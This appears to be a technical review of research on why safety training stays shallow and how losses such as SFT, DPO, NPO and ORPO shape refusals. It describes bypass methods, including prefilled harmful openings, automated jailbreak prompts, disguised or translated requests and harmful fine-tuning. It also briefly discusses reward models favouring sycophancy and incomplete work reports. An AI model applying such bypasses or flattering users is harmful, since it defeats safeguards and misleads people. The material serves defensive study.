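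Kim and colleagues had more success with this order. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,600 reasoning examples for 1,000 harmful prompts, then used GRPO on both harmful and harmless prompts. The examples did not all have to be safe, and they deliberately kept the supervised stage light. When they used a higher learning rate and twice as many passes through the data, the model's answers became less varied and reinforcement learning achieved a worse balance between safety and false refusals. They attribute this mainly to the harmless prompts, where a model with more varied answers had more chances to produce a helpful one.

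## Harmful text after the first words of a reply

A short supervised phase on refusals can correct a model that otherwise gives only harmful answers, but it mainly teaches the model how to begin a refusal. If the first few words of a harmful reply are already in place, the same model may continue it.

### Saturation within one answer

Supervised training pushes up each token of a refusal with a weight of one minus that token's probability. Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens, and the model gives the first one, "Sorry", a probability of 0.001 and each token after "Sorry" a probability of 0.99. The first token then has a weight of 0.999, while the other 39 have a combined weight of 0.39. Once training has made "Sorry" likely, the whole example changes the model little.

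This training never shows the model what to do after a harmful opening. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training cuts the first factor from 0.9 to 0.001, the answer becomes 900 times less likely even if the second factor does not change. This lowers the answer's log-probability by 6.8 nats, and a drop of that size has the same effect on the DPO loss wherever in the answer it occurs.

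### Evidence that safety training changes mostly the opening

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem shallow safety alignment. The paper studies the base (pre-trained only) and safety-trained chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. On 330 harmful requests, Llama's chat model began 96.1 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

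The researchers then started the base models' replies with the first words of a refusal and let the models continue. The table shows the share of replies that were harmful.

| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Both models had learned to finish a refusal during pre-training, so safety training could achieve most of its visible effect by training them to produce the first few words. To see whether it had done more, Qi and colleagues compared the base and chat models' predictions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed strongly at the first few tokens and much less after that. When a reply already contained the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero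 to more than half.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to missing data. People who write training examples do not naturally write replies that start with a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalises the text that would follow one.

Their remedy is to train on recovery examples, in which the model sees a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, and the target is a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came straight after the request, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text. They also trained on the model's own answers to harmless requests to preserve its normal behaviour.

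| Test | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun harmfully | 42 to 57% | 3 to 5% |
| Automated search for adversarial prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. Its win rate on the conversational benchmark AlpacaEval fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

### A bound on the gradient of late tokens

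Missing data explains why the model never learns to recover. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add an argument about gradients in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume autoregressive consistency, which means that after some position t_c, the base model gives each next token of a training answer a probability above 1 − ε, whether the answer is a refusal or harmful.

Let A be the matrix that records how each token's probability responds to each logit. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of its squared entries is at most the sum of its diagonal:

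‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σ pᵢ² ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

If the logits' sensitivity to the parameters is at most C, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is below C√(2ε). The losses use log probabilities, which adds a division by the token's probability. For answers of at most T tokens, the gradient from all the late tokens together is then bounded as follows:

SFT: (T − t_c) · C√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

DPO: 2β(T − t_c) · C√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

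The DPO bound contains a 2 because DPO trains on both a refusal and a harmful answer. The updates that early tokens cause also have little effect on late predictions, because a small change in the logits barely alters the probability of a token that is already nearly certain. Lyu and colleagues repeat this argument for each training step and conclude that late predictions stay close to the base model's.

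The assumption is much stronger than Lyu and colleagues' measurements support. On 256 harmful requests, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, and claim only a "soft" version of the assumption. But at ε = 0.5 their bound for a single token is 2C, which rules nothing out because the gradient of a token's log probability can never exceed √2 · C, or about 1.41C.

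A direct calculation gives a tighter limit of √2 · C(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. At p = 0.5, this is half the maximum. If each of the 39 later tokens in the 40-token refusal had this probability, their combined weight would be 19.5, compared with about 1 for the first token.

Late tokens in real refusals are thus only partly saturated, so saturation alone cannot explain why they have little effect on safety. One likely reason is that their gradients mostly concern wording. One example favours "request" and another "question", so their gradients partly cancel, while nearly every example pushes the first token towards a refusal. The late tokens also follow a refusal opening, so even a strong gradient on them would teach the model little about breaking off a harmful reply.

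The theorem for many training steps also holds only if the learning rate, multiplied by the number of steps and the largest gradient, stays below a fixed limit. This caps how far training can move the model, so the theorem covers only short runs. It assumes that such a run is long enough to correct the opening.

Training can greatly lower the probability of late tokens in unsafe answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the log probability of each token in these answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 with its baseline training, which makes a token about 27 times less likely. Presenting the training data in stages increased the average drop to 9.0, which makes a token about 8,100 times less likely.

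Token-level unlikelihood might also suppress harmful tokens late in a reply, because it penalises tokens most strongly when the model is nearly certain to produce them. It would lower the probability of ordinary words such as "the" too, so a developer would have to choose which tokens to penalise.

### Recovering partway through a refusal

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a model can recover when harmful text appears in the middle of a refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same supervised loss on three versions of the data: ordinary refusals, recoveries from a harmful opening, and recoveries from harmful text placed anywhere in a refusal. For each example in the third version, they tried 32 positions and trained on the one where the model most strongly favoured continuing the harmful text.

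The table gives the share of failures, averaged over harmful passages of four lengths.

| Training data | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80% | 82% |
| Recoveries from the start | 12% | 26% |
| Recoveries from any point | 13% | 4% |

The loss was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the data. After ten passes through ordinary refusals, the model still failed about four times in five. Training it to recover from harmful text at the start of a reply helped only partly when the harmful text came in the middle, even though the reply had already begun to refuse. The model seems to learn to recover in the situations it was trained on.

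The results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, except that training on any point made Gemma fail more often when the harmful text came at the start (22 per cent compared with 16). A reply counted as harmful if the next 50 tokens contained no stock refusal phrase. This crude scoring favours models that have just learned such phrases. Lyu and colleagues did not report how often the trained models refused harmless requests.

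### Does a token's position weaken its gradient?

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation based on token position. They argue that early tokens get stronger gradients because they have "shorter dependency chains", while the signal for later tokens is diluted as it passes through a longer context. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect early positions receive gradients from many parts of the loss.

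This does not fit how transformer language models train. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers and receives the correct preceding text during training, so the gradient from the fiftieth token does not have to travel back through 49 earlier predictions. A later token can send gradient through more earlier positions, but these extra routes are not longer. All positions share the same parameters, so none belong only to the early positions.

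Recovery training is a good test of whether a late position is enough to weaken the gradient. If it were, recovery training should have worked badly, because the refusal can begin 100 tokens into a reply. Yet 256 requests and the ordinary supervised loss were enough to teach the refusal. This makes sense if the gradient depends on the token's probability, because "I cannot" is very unlikely in the middle of harmful instructions and so gets a weight close to one.

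Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size by token position but report no values for it. Qi and colleagues measured gradient size by position while training a safe chat model on harmful examples. The gradient was largest at the first few tokens, where the loss was also highest. This is consistent with the probability explanation, but the unlikely tokens were also the early ones, so the result doesn't separate the effect of low probability from that of early position.

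While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, Bach and colleagues lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did, in proportion to the difference. The rate of harmful replies after a harmful opening fell from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent. Whatever the cause of those replies, safety training must have changed the model's predictions after the opening, apparently in the right direction but not far enough.

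They also built a similar penalty into training. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it cut harmful replies after a harmful opening from 23.0 to 0.5 per cent. Recovery examples cut them to 0.8 per cent, a difference of one reply among 384 test prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the penalty cut the rate from 85.9 to only 44.3 per cent. The training data contained 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, so the method also supplied contexts that ordinary safety training lacks, and its success is therefore not evidence that position was the cause.

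### Recoveries combined with NPO

Zhao and colleagues' DOOR loss, which combines supervised refusals with NPO, also uses recovery examples. Its supervised part trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening of random length, and the weight on that refusal stays high until the model has learned to recover.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, both already safety-tuned, on 400 harmful requests and 400 general examples. The next table shows the share of harmful replies in two tests and the share of prompts each model refused on XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals. W-DOOR is a version of DOOR that gives some refusal tokens more weight.

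| Training | Llama, harmful opening | Llama, automated attack | Llama, XSTest refusals | Gemma, harmful opening | Gemma, automated attack | Gemma, XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 34.6% | 19.0% | 42.2% |
| SFT with recoveries | 7.1% | 14.3% | 39.6% | 1.0% | 15.6% | 40.0% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 45.6% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 43.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 40.7% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 40.7% |
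| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.0% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 44.0% |

Zhao and colleagues give results for NPO on its own only in plots. In these, its failure rate after harmful openings is closer to DPO's than to supervised training's.

The high XSTest figures probably do not measure needless refusals. Zhao and colleagues describe them as the share of 350 safe requests that a model refused, but 39.6 and 45.6 per cent are impossible with 350 requests. Every figure in those columns fits a total of 450, which is the size of the full benchmark, including 200 unsafe prompts. If the researchers used all 450, a model that refused only the unsafe prompts would score 44.4 per cent. In that case, Llama trained with DPO must have refused at least five safe prompts, but W-DOOR's higher rate could come from refusing more of the unsafe ones.

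DPO reduced Gemma's general ability more than DOOR or supervised training did. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 53.6 per cent to 47.8 after DPO, 50.4 after DOOR and 51.3 after supervised training.

### How much comes from the loss and how much from the data

Zhao and colleagues trained models using the losses with and without recovery examples. With the loss held fixed, adding the examples clearly reduced harmful replies after a harmful opening, but the reduction was smaller with DPO than with supervised training.

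For harmful openings, the recovery examples in the training data matter more than the NPO part of DOOR. Supervised training with recoveries cut Llama's failures from 54.7 to 7.1 per cent, and DOOR cut them only slightly further, to 5.5 per cent. On Gemma the two methods did almost equally well. NPO helped more against the automated attack, reducing failures from 14.3 to 9.3 per cent on Llama and from 15.6 to 10.6 per cent on Gemma.

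The gap between DPO and supervised training is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the DPO figures in the table come from a run with recovery examples. They also set β to 0.5, which makes DPO saturate early. At a margin of 10 nats, the sigmoid that scales its gradient is 0.0067, compared with 0.27 at β = 0.1. The NPO part of DOOR also saturates early, but the supervised part does not depend on β.

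A lower β might not be enough to close the gap. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the tokens of a safe reply even less probability than the original model had. A lower β could make this effect, called likelihood displacement, worse because the gradient would last longer.

No loss in this comparison greatly reduced failures in long conversations that lead gradually to a harmful request. Llama failed in 52.1 per cent of these conversations before training, 48.9 per cent after DOOR and 44.7 per cent after W-DOOR. The training data contained no such conversations.

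Supervised training with recoveries changed the model's predictions more evenly along the answer, while DPO and NPO mainly changed the first few tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained a model to reason about safety and also found a large and lasting difference from the base model on safety data. However, Qi and colleagues warn that such a difference doesn't show whether the predictions have become safer.

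### Weighting the tokens that matter

In W-DOOR, each refusal token gets a weight of

(π* / π_ref)^(1/τ)

where π* is the token's probability under a DPO-trained model, π_ref its probability under the reference model, and τ is 5. A token that DPO has made 1,000 times likelier gets a weight of 4, and one that it has left unchanged gets a weight of 1. This concentrates training on words such as "cannot", which turn the reply towards a refusal. W-DOOR lowered Llama's failures after a harmful opening from 5.5 to 3.4 per cent. Other formulas for the weights worked about equally well, so the exact choice seems unimportant.

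Models that reason before they answer have a related problem, because safe reasoning can precede a harmful answer. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) found that about 15 per cent of the failures examined had either safe reasoning with an unsafe answer or the reverse. Its method computes separate DPO losses for the reasoning and the final answer. A judge model scores the harmfulness of each part, and the method gives more weight to the part whose scores differ more between the preferred and rejected replies.

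Splitting the loss also prevents a large margin on one part from shrinking the gradient on the other. Suppose β is 0.1 and the preferred reasoning has gained 50 nats on the rejected reasoning, but the final answers have not moved apart. Ordinary DPO computes a single margin of 50 nats for the whole reply, so the sigmoid that scales its gradient is 0.0067. With separate losses, the sigmoid for the final answer is still 0.5.

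However, the weights can cause a problem when one reply has better reasoning and the other has a better final answer. If the preferred reply's reasoning is 1 point worse and its final answer is 3 points better, the formula gives the reasoning a weight of −0.5 and the answer a weight of 1.5. The negative weight correctly lowers the probability of the worse reasoning, but that part of the loss then has no lower limit, as in gradient ascent.

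Hu and colleagues applied ordinary DPO after supervised training on safety examples without reasoning, but applied the segment-weighted version after supervised training on examples with safe reasoning. The table gives the average share of harmful replies across a range of adversarial tests.

| Model | SFT without reasoning | Then ordinary DPO | SFT with reasoning | Then segment-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
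| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

The segment-weighted models gave fewer harmful replies than those trained with ordinary DPO, but they also started from a lower rate, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference. The difference is large only on Llama-2 and Mistral, and most of it comes from requests in languages other than English. On those requests, the rate with segment weighting was 4.1 per cent on Llama-2, compared with 26.4 with ordinary DPO, and 1.7 per cent on Mistral, compared with 13.4. On plain English requests, the segment-weighted Llama-2 did slightly worse, at 8.4 per cent compared with 6.6. Hu and colleagues also report much better general accuracy on Mistral with segment weighting than with ordinary DPO. But the DPO accuracy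 they give for Mistral is identical to Llama-2's, down to the standard deviation, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

Developers can also use saturation deliberately to protect a refusal that the model has already learned. Because so much of a model's safety depends on the first few tokens of its reply, later training can remove it quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six steps. Recovery training gave little protection against this fine-tuning.

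They therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that multiplies each token's supervised gradient by

2σ(−βₜd)

where d is how far training has raised that token's log probability above its value in the safe model, and βₜ depends on the token's position. They set βₜ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for those after the fifth. Once a token has gained 2 nats, the factor is 0.04 near the start of a reply and 0.90 later on. In a repeat of the attack, harmful replies reached 4.6 per cent with this loss, compared with 88.9 per cent with ordinary supervised training. On harmless tasks the cost was small for summarising conversations, where the score was 50.1 instead of 51.7, but larger for mathematics, where Llama's accuracy was 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7.

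## Three losses on one controlled task, and what changed inside the model

Comparisons such as the one behind DOOR start from real models that have already had safety training, so the effect of the new loss is hard to isolate. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by training one model from scratch on a small artificial task, applying three safety losses to it, and examining how each loss changed the weights.

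### The task

Each input has two operations and a string of 15 to 25 symbols. An operation replaces every symbol with another according to a fixed table, and the correct output is the string after both operations. An operation stands for a verb such as "design", and a string stands for an object such as "cycle" or "bomb". Designing a bomb is harmful, but designing a cycle or giving the history of bombs is not.

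The strings come from two families. Of the ten operations in the safety data, two are safe with both families, two are unsafe with both, and six are safe only with the first. For those six, the model must also use the string to determine whether to refuse. It refuses by outputting a special null symbol at every position.

The model has about 3 million parameters and six layers. It first learned the strings and operations over 100,000 steps. Safety fine-tuning then took 10,000 steps, at a learning rate of 0.0001 or 0.00001.

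The supervised loss raised the probability of the good output, which was a row of null symbols for an unsafe input and the correct string for a safe one. The unlearning loss was the supervised loss minus γ times the same loss on the bad output. This adds a little gradient ascent, without the fading that NPO provides. The DPO loss was

−log σ(βg₊ − γg₋)

where g₊ is the log probability that the good output has gained since safety training began, and g₋ is the same quantity for the bad output. Ordinary DPO uses β for both. Here β was 0.1, while γ was 0.01 at the higher learning rate and 0.002 at the lower one. A change in the good output therefore counted 10 or 50 times as much as an equal change in the bad one, which brings this version closer to supervised training than ordinary DPO is.

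### What each loss achieved

Jain and colleagues also tested three kinds of disguised unsafe input. "Mixed operations" pairs a safe operation with an unsafe one, like a request for both the history and the design of a bomb. "Mixed strings" combines symbols from both families, like a request to design a cycle and a bomb. "New symbol" refers to an operation the model knows by a different name, one that never appeared in the safety data, much like translating a harmful request into another language.

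The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Done" means that the output matched the instruction, which is a failure for every unsafe input.

| Loss | Learning rate | Safe, done | Unsafe, refused | Unsafe, done | Mixed operations, done | Mixed strings, done | New symbol, done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0001 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| SFT | 0.00001 | 99.7 | 100 | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
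| DPO | 0.0001 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| DPO | 0.00001 | 98.7 | 100 | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Unlearning | 0.0001 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Unlearning | 0.00001 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |

All three losses looked almost perfect on plain safe and unsafe inputs. DPO and unlearning did much better than supervised training on mixed operations, but every loss failed on mixed strings and new symbols.

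The two columns for plain unsafe inputs add up to more than 100 per cent, so they cannot both describe the model's free output. Jain and colleagues do not explain this, but they may have scored each symbol after giving the model the correct preceding ones, as in training. "Unsafe, done" would then measure how readily the model continues a harmful output that has already begun. Supervised training never includes such outputs, while DPO and unlearning lower the probability of every symbol in them, which would explain the gap between 51.6 and 5.0 per cent. Even if so, some of the failures on disguised inputs are real, because a score of 100 per cent requires the first symbol to be wrong too.

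Unlike supervised training, DPO and unlearning also trained on bad outputs, so their advantage reflects the data as well as the loss. The effect of the learning rate is clearest for supervised training, because for the other two losses Jain and colleagues also used a larger γ at the higher rate, which pushed the model relatively harder away from bad outputs.

### A small change that acts on unsafe inputs

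Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward block, or MLP, which multiplies the model's internal state a by a matrix of weights W. Safety fine-tuning adds a change ΔW to this matrix, so the result becomes

Wa + ΔWa

With all three losses, ΔWa was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that W hardly produces. Unsafe inputs therefore gained a component that safe inputs lacked, which later layers could use to produce null symbols.

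In the deeper layers, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. The unsafe cluster stretched along a single direction, which accounted for about 62 per cent of its spread after DPO at the higher learning rate. The largest direction in the safe cluster accounted for about 12 per cent. The model's output also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones.

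The clusters were further apart after DPO or unlearning than after supervised training. They were also further apart at the higher learning rate.

The change had little effect on disguised inputs. ΔWa was nearly as small for them as for safe inputs, and their internal states lay closer to the safe cluster. For this analysis, however, Jain and colleagues kept only the disguised inputs that the model had treated as safe. Such inputs are likely to have internal states like those of safe inputs, so the resemblance does not by itself show what caused the failure.

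Their interventions give better evidence of cause. They replaced the original weights W with W + αΔW, where ΔW is the change made by safety training, and varied α from 0 (no safety training) to 1.5 (one and a half times the trained change). Increasing α moved the clusters apart. Raising it above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to disguised inputs, with little loss of performance on safe ones, but did not improve the DPO or unlearning models in this way. Adding the weight change from unlearning to the supervised model also made that model more resistant.

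The evidence from real models is narrower. Jain and colleagues compared the pre-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with Meta's chat versions, using about 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts, each combining a verb with an object. Safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat models. In Llama-2, the weight change again pointed mostly away from the original weights' directions, and training had moved the model's internal states more for unsafe prompts than for safe ones.

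Meta had not released a version with instruction tuning alone, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training. It also cannot rank the three losses, because each chat model came from a single training process. In their conference slides, Jain and colleagues say they verified only some of their claims on Llama.

### How DPO suppresses toxic text

A second line of work traces a real fault, toxic language, to individual neurons. Each neuron in an MLP has a key vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the model's current internal state, and a value vector, which it adds to that state in proportion to its response. Some value vectors make swear words and insults more likely.

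In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *ThinkSafe*, studied how DPO affects these neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They made 24,576 pairs, each containing the model's normal continuation of a Wikipedia sentence and one steered towards toxicity. Training on these pairs cut the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

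The toxic value vectors barely changed. The neurons responded less because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the internal state away from the region that activates them. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by 10, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458. They conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic components rather than removing them.

This experiment shows that the model can still produce toxic text, but not that reduced activity in toxic neurons caused most of the improvement, because amplifying those neurons might have made the original model more toxic too.

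In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024; not the Yang and colleagues who proposed CPO) tested that claim on four models. Their team included the lead researcher of the earlier study. They set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activity after DPO and measured how much toxicity fell. The table shows each fall as a share of the full reduction from DPO.

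| Model | 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity | All neurons that moved away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 117% |

Toxic neurons therefore explain at most a quarter of the effect, and the rest comes from small shifts in activity across the whole network. Yang and colleagues sort the helpful shifts into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before training. Training makes the neurons that promote toxicity less active and those that oppose it more active.

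The four groups together contain 52 to 58 per cent of all MLP neurons, and Yang and colleagues selected them because they had moved in the helpful direction. Unsurprisingly, copying all these shifts reproduces DPO's effect, and can exceed it by leaving out the neurons that moved the other way.

Yang and colleagues ran a further experiment that is more informative because it uses no results from DPO. They changed the activity of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, choosing the direction of each change by the neuron's alignment with toxicity. This matched or beat DPO's toxicity score on all four models, but the models' text overlapped less with real Wikipedia continuations. So small changes across many neurons are enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

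### Do different losses leave different refusal mechanisms?

The toxicity studies examined only DPO. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared ordinary supervised training, supervised training on answers that include safety reasoning, and ORPO on each of three pre-trained models. ORPO combines the supervised loss with a term that favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and it needs no reference model.

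In the table, the first figure is the percentage of harmful replies to WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
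| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO made the models much more resistant to attack, but its training data may explain part of its lead. The supervised runs used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 general ones. ORPO used 11,179 prompts, apparently all from the safety dataset, because it needed pairs of answers.

To compare the mechanisms, Nguyen and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after ordinary supervised training and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after reasoning training.

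The reasoning result may arise because a model that reasons first does not have to choose between refusing and complying at the start of its reply, so its internal state there may contain less information about the decision. Measuring the direction at the end of the reasoning would test this.

Nguyen and colleagues also swapped the outputs of individual components between harmful and harmless prompts to see which affected refusal. In Llama, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) reduced refusal. Its effect was −0.33 after supervised training, −0.20 after reasoning training and −0.15 after ORPO. The supervised versions of Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar persuasion. Nguyen and colleagues link this to the models' reliance on attention heads. Qwen relied more on MLPs and was more vulnerable to encoded requests, whatever the loss.

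This link between mechanism and weakness is only a correlation across a few models. In Gemma, the ranking of important components after supervised training and ORPO changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts. Two runs of the same ORPO model gave different decisions on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. The evidence that training methods leave different refusal directions is stronger than the evidence that a particular component causes a particular weakness.

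In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing safety training survives further training on harmless tasks. They compared six training objectives on subjects such as mathematics and law. With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the objective made little difference to how often jailbreaks succeeded. With several hundred thousand, supervised training and DPO left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more vulnerable on the mathematics task, while ORPO left it least vulnerable.

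The pattern is weaker in Vennemeyer and colleagues' averages across training lengths. On mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time after supervised training, 9.1 per cent after DPO and 6.8 per cent after ORPO, but 11.5 per cent after supervised training with a KL penalty. On the other three subjects, the rates for all six objectives were between 10.8 and 12.4 per cent, with error margins of nearly 2 points. Vennemeyer and colleagues define DPO without a reference model, so their DPO results may not apply to standard DPO.

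### Is saturation the reason the changes are small?

Saturation could explain why safety training changes the weights so little. Lee and colleagues' run is compatible with this but does not confirm it. They stopped training after about 6,000 of their 24,576 pairs, when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved. That loss can level off while the training gradient is still strong, and they do not report the gradient weight at that point.

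Lee and colleagues suggest instead that the KL term common in RLHF keeps the changes small, and Yang and colleagues give the same explanation. For DPO, this explanation barely differs from saturation, because the reference model limits training only by weakening the gradient as the margin grows.

Neither explanation accounts for all of Jain and colleagues' results. Their supervised loss has no reference model, and their unlearning loss includes gradient ascent, which never saturates, yet both produced the same kind of selective change as DPO.

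A simpler explanation is that small weight changes are enough to change how a large network behaves. A neuron in GPT-2 Medium adds up 1,024 weighted inputs. If every input has size 1 and training moves each weight by 0.001, with every move pushing the sum in the same direction, the sum changes by about 1. Later layers can add to the effect.

*MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO as shifting the model's internal state by roughly the same vector on every prompt. The argument for this is most direct when all training pairs contrast the same two tokens, such as "Sorry" and "Sure". For whole answers, the argument is exact only at the first token where the answers differ, and different token pairs may shift the state in different directions.

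Jain and colleagues' attempt to push the weights further in the same direction is a more direct test of whether training stopped too early. If saturation had stopped all three losses short of a better model in that direction, increasing α above 1 should have helped all three. It helped only supervised training, which fits the explanation because the supervised loss saturates once the model assigns a probability near 1 to the refusals in its training data. For DPO and unlearning, the remaining failures on disguised inputs probably had another cause, such as the absence of similar inputs from the safety data.

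The paper's DPO loss may not have saturated. Suppose the model initially gave each null symbol a probability of one in a million, and a refusal has 20 symbols. By the time the refusal is nearly certain, its log-probability has risen by 276 nats. If the loss sums over symbols, this gain alone reduces the sigmoid in DPO's weight from 0.5 to about 10⁻¹². If the loss averages over symbols, as standard cross-entropy code usually does, the gain is only 13.8 nats and the sigmoid is still about 0.20.

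Small changes in the model's weights are therefore poor evidence of saturation. A developer can check for saturation by recording the average gradient weight during training and how far the model's weights have moved. If the model's weights have barely moved and the gradient weight is still near its starting value, the loss has not saturated.

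## Subtle failures that raters and reward models miss

In Jain and colleagues' artificial task, every training label was correct, so all three losses pushed the model toward the right behaviour. People who rate real answers make mistakes, especially about faulty answers that look good, such as flattery, convincing errors, and reports on finished work that leave out what went wrong. The scorer gives such an answer nearly the same score as a sound one, and training reduces the fault only if the faulty answer scores lower.

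### What a small reward gap does

In the two-answer model, the reinforcement-learning update has a weight of p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the probability of the faulty answer and Δ is how far the sound answer outscores it. Suppose three faults each start at p = 0.5 and get the same amount of training (learning rate times number of steps = 25). The table shows p after that training, and where p would settle under a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

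| Fault | Reward gap Δ | First push | p after training, no KL penalty | Final p with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 4 | 1 | 1.1% | practically 0 |
| Flattery, scored slightly low | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 42% | 38% |
| Flattery, scored slightly high | −0.05 | −0.0125 | 58% | 62% |

Without the penalty, 80 times as much training would reduce flattery in the second row to 1.1 per cent as well, and raise it in the third row to 98.9 per cent. With the penalty, training stops at a margin of Δ/β, which is only half a nat for both rows, so extra steps change nothing.

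GRPO divides by the standard deviation of scores in the group, which can magnify a small gap in score. But answers usually differ in other ways that also affect their scores. If those differences alone produce a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.05 stays at about 0.05 after the division.

Small biases among raters can have large effects. Under the standard formula, if 55 per cent of raters prefer the flattering answer, a reward model that fits their votes exactly scores it 0.2 higher than the alternative. With β = 0.1, training then stops at a margin of 2 nats, and a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training now flatters the user 88 per cent of the time.

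### Do raters and reward models favour agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a bias towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. They had a language model describe about 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then used Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected which answer people chose. With the other features held equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen, so the two effects compete when the user is wrong.

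They also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored an answer that agreed with it above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. A fuller correction, which explained why the user was wrong, usually scored higher than the agreeable answer. But on the most challenging misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time, and in those cases reinforcement learning would push the model towards the falsehood.

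If a model's honest corrections are curt, the reward model may penalise the curtness more than it rewards the truth, in which case training will make corrections rarer. Supervised training on good corrections beforehand would give reinforcement learning better ones to reinforce.

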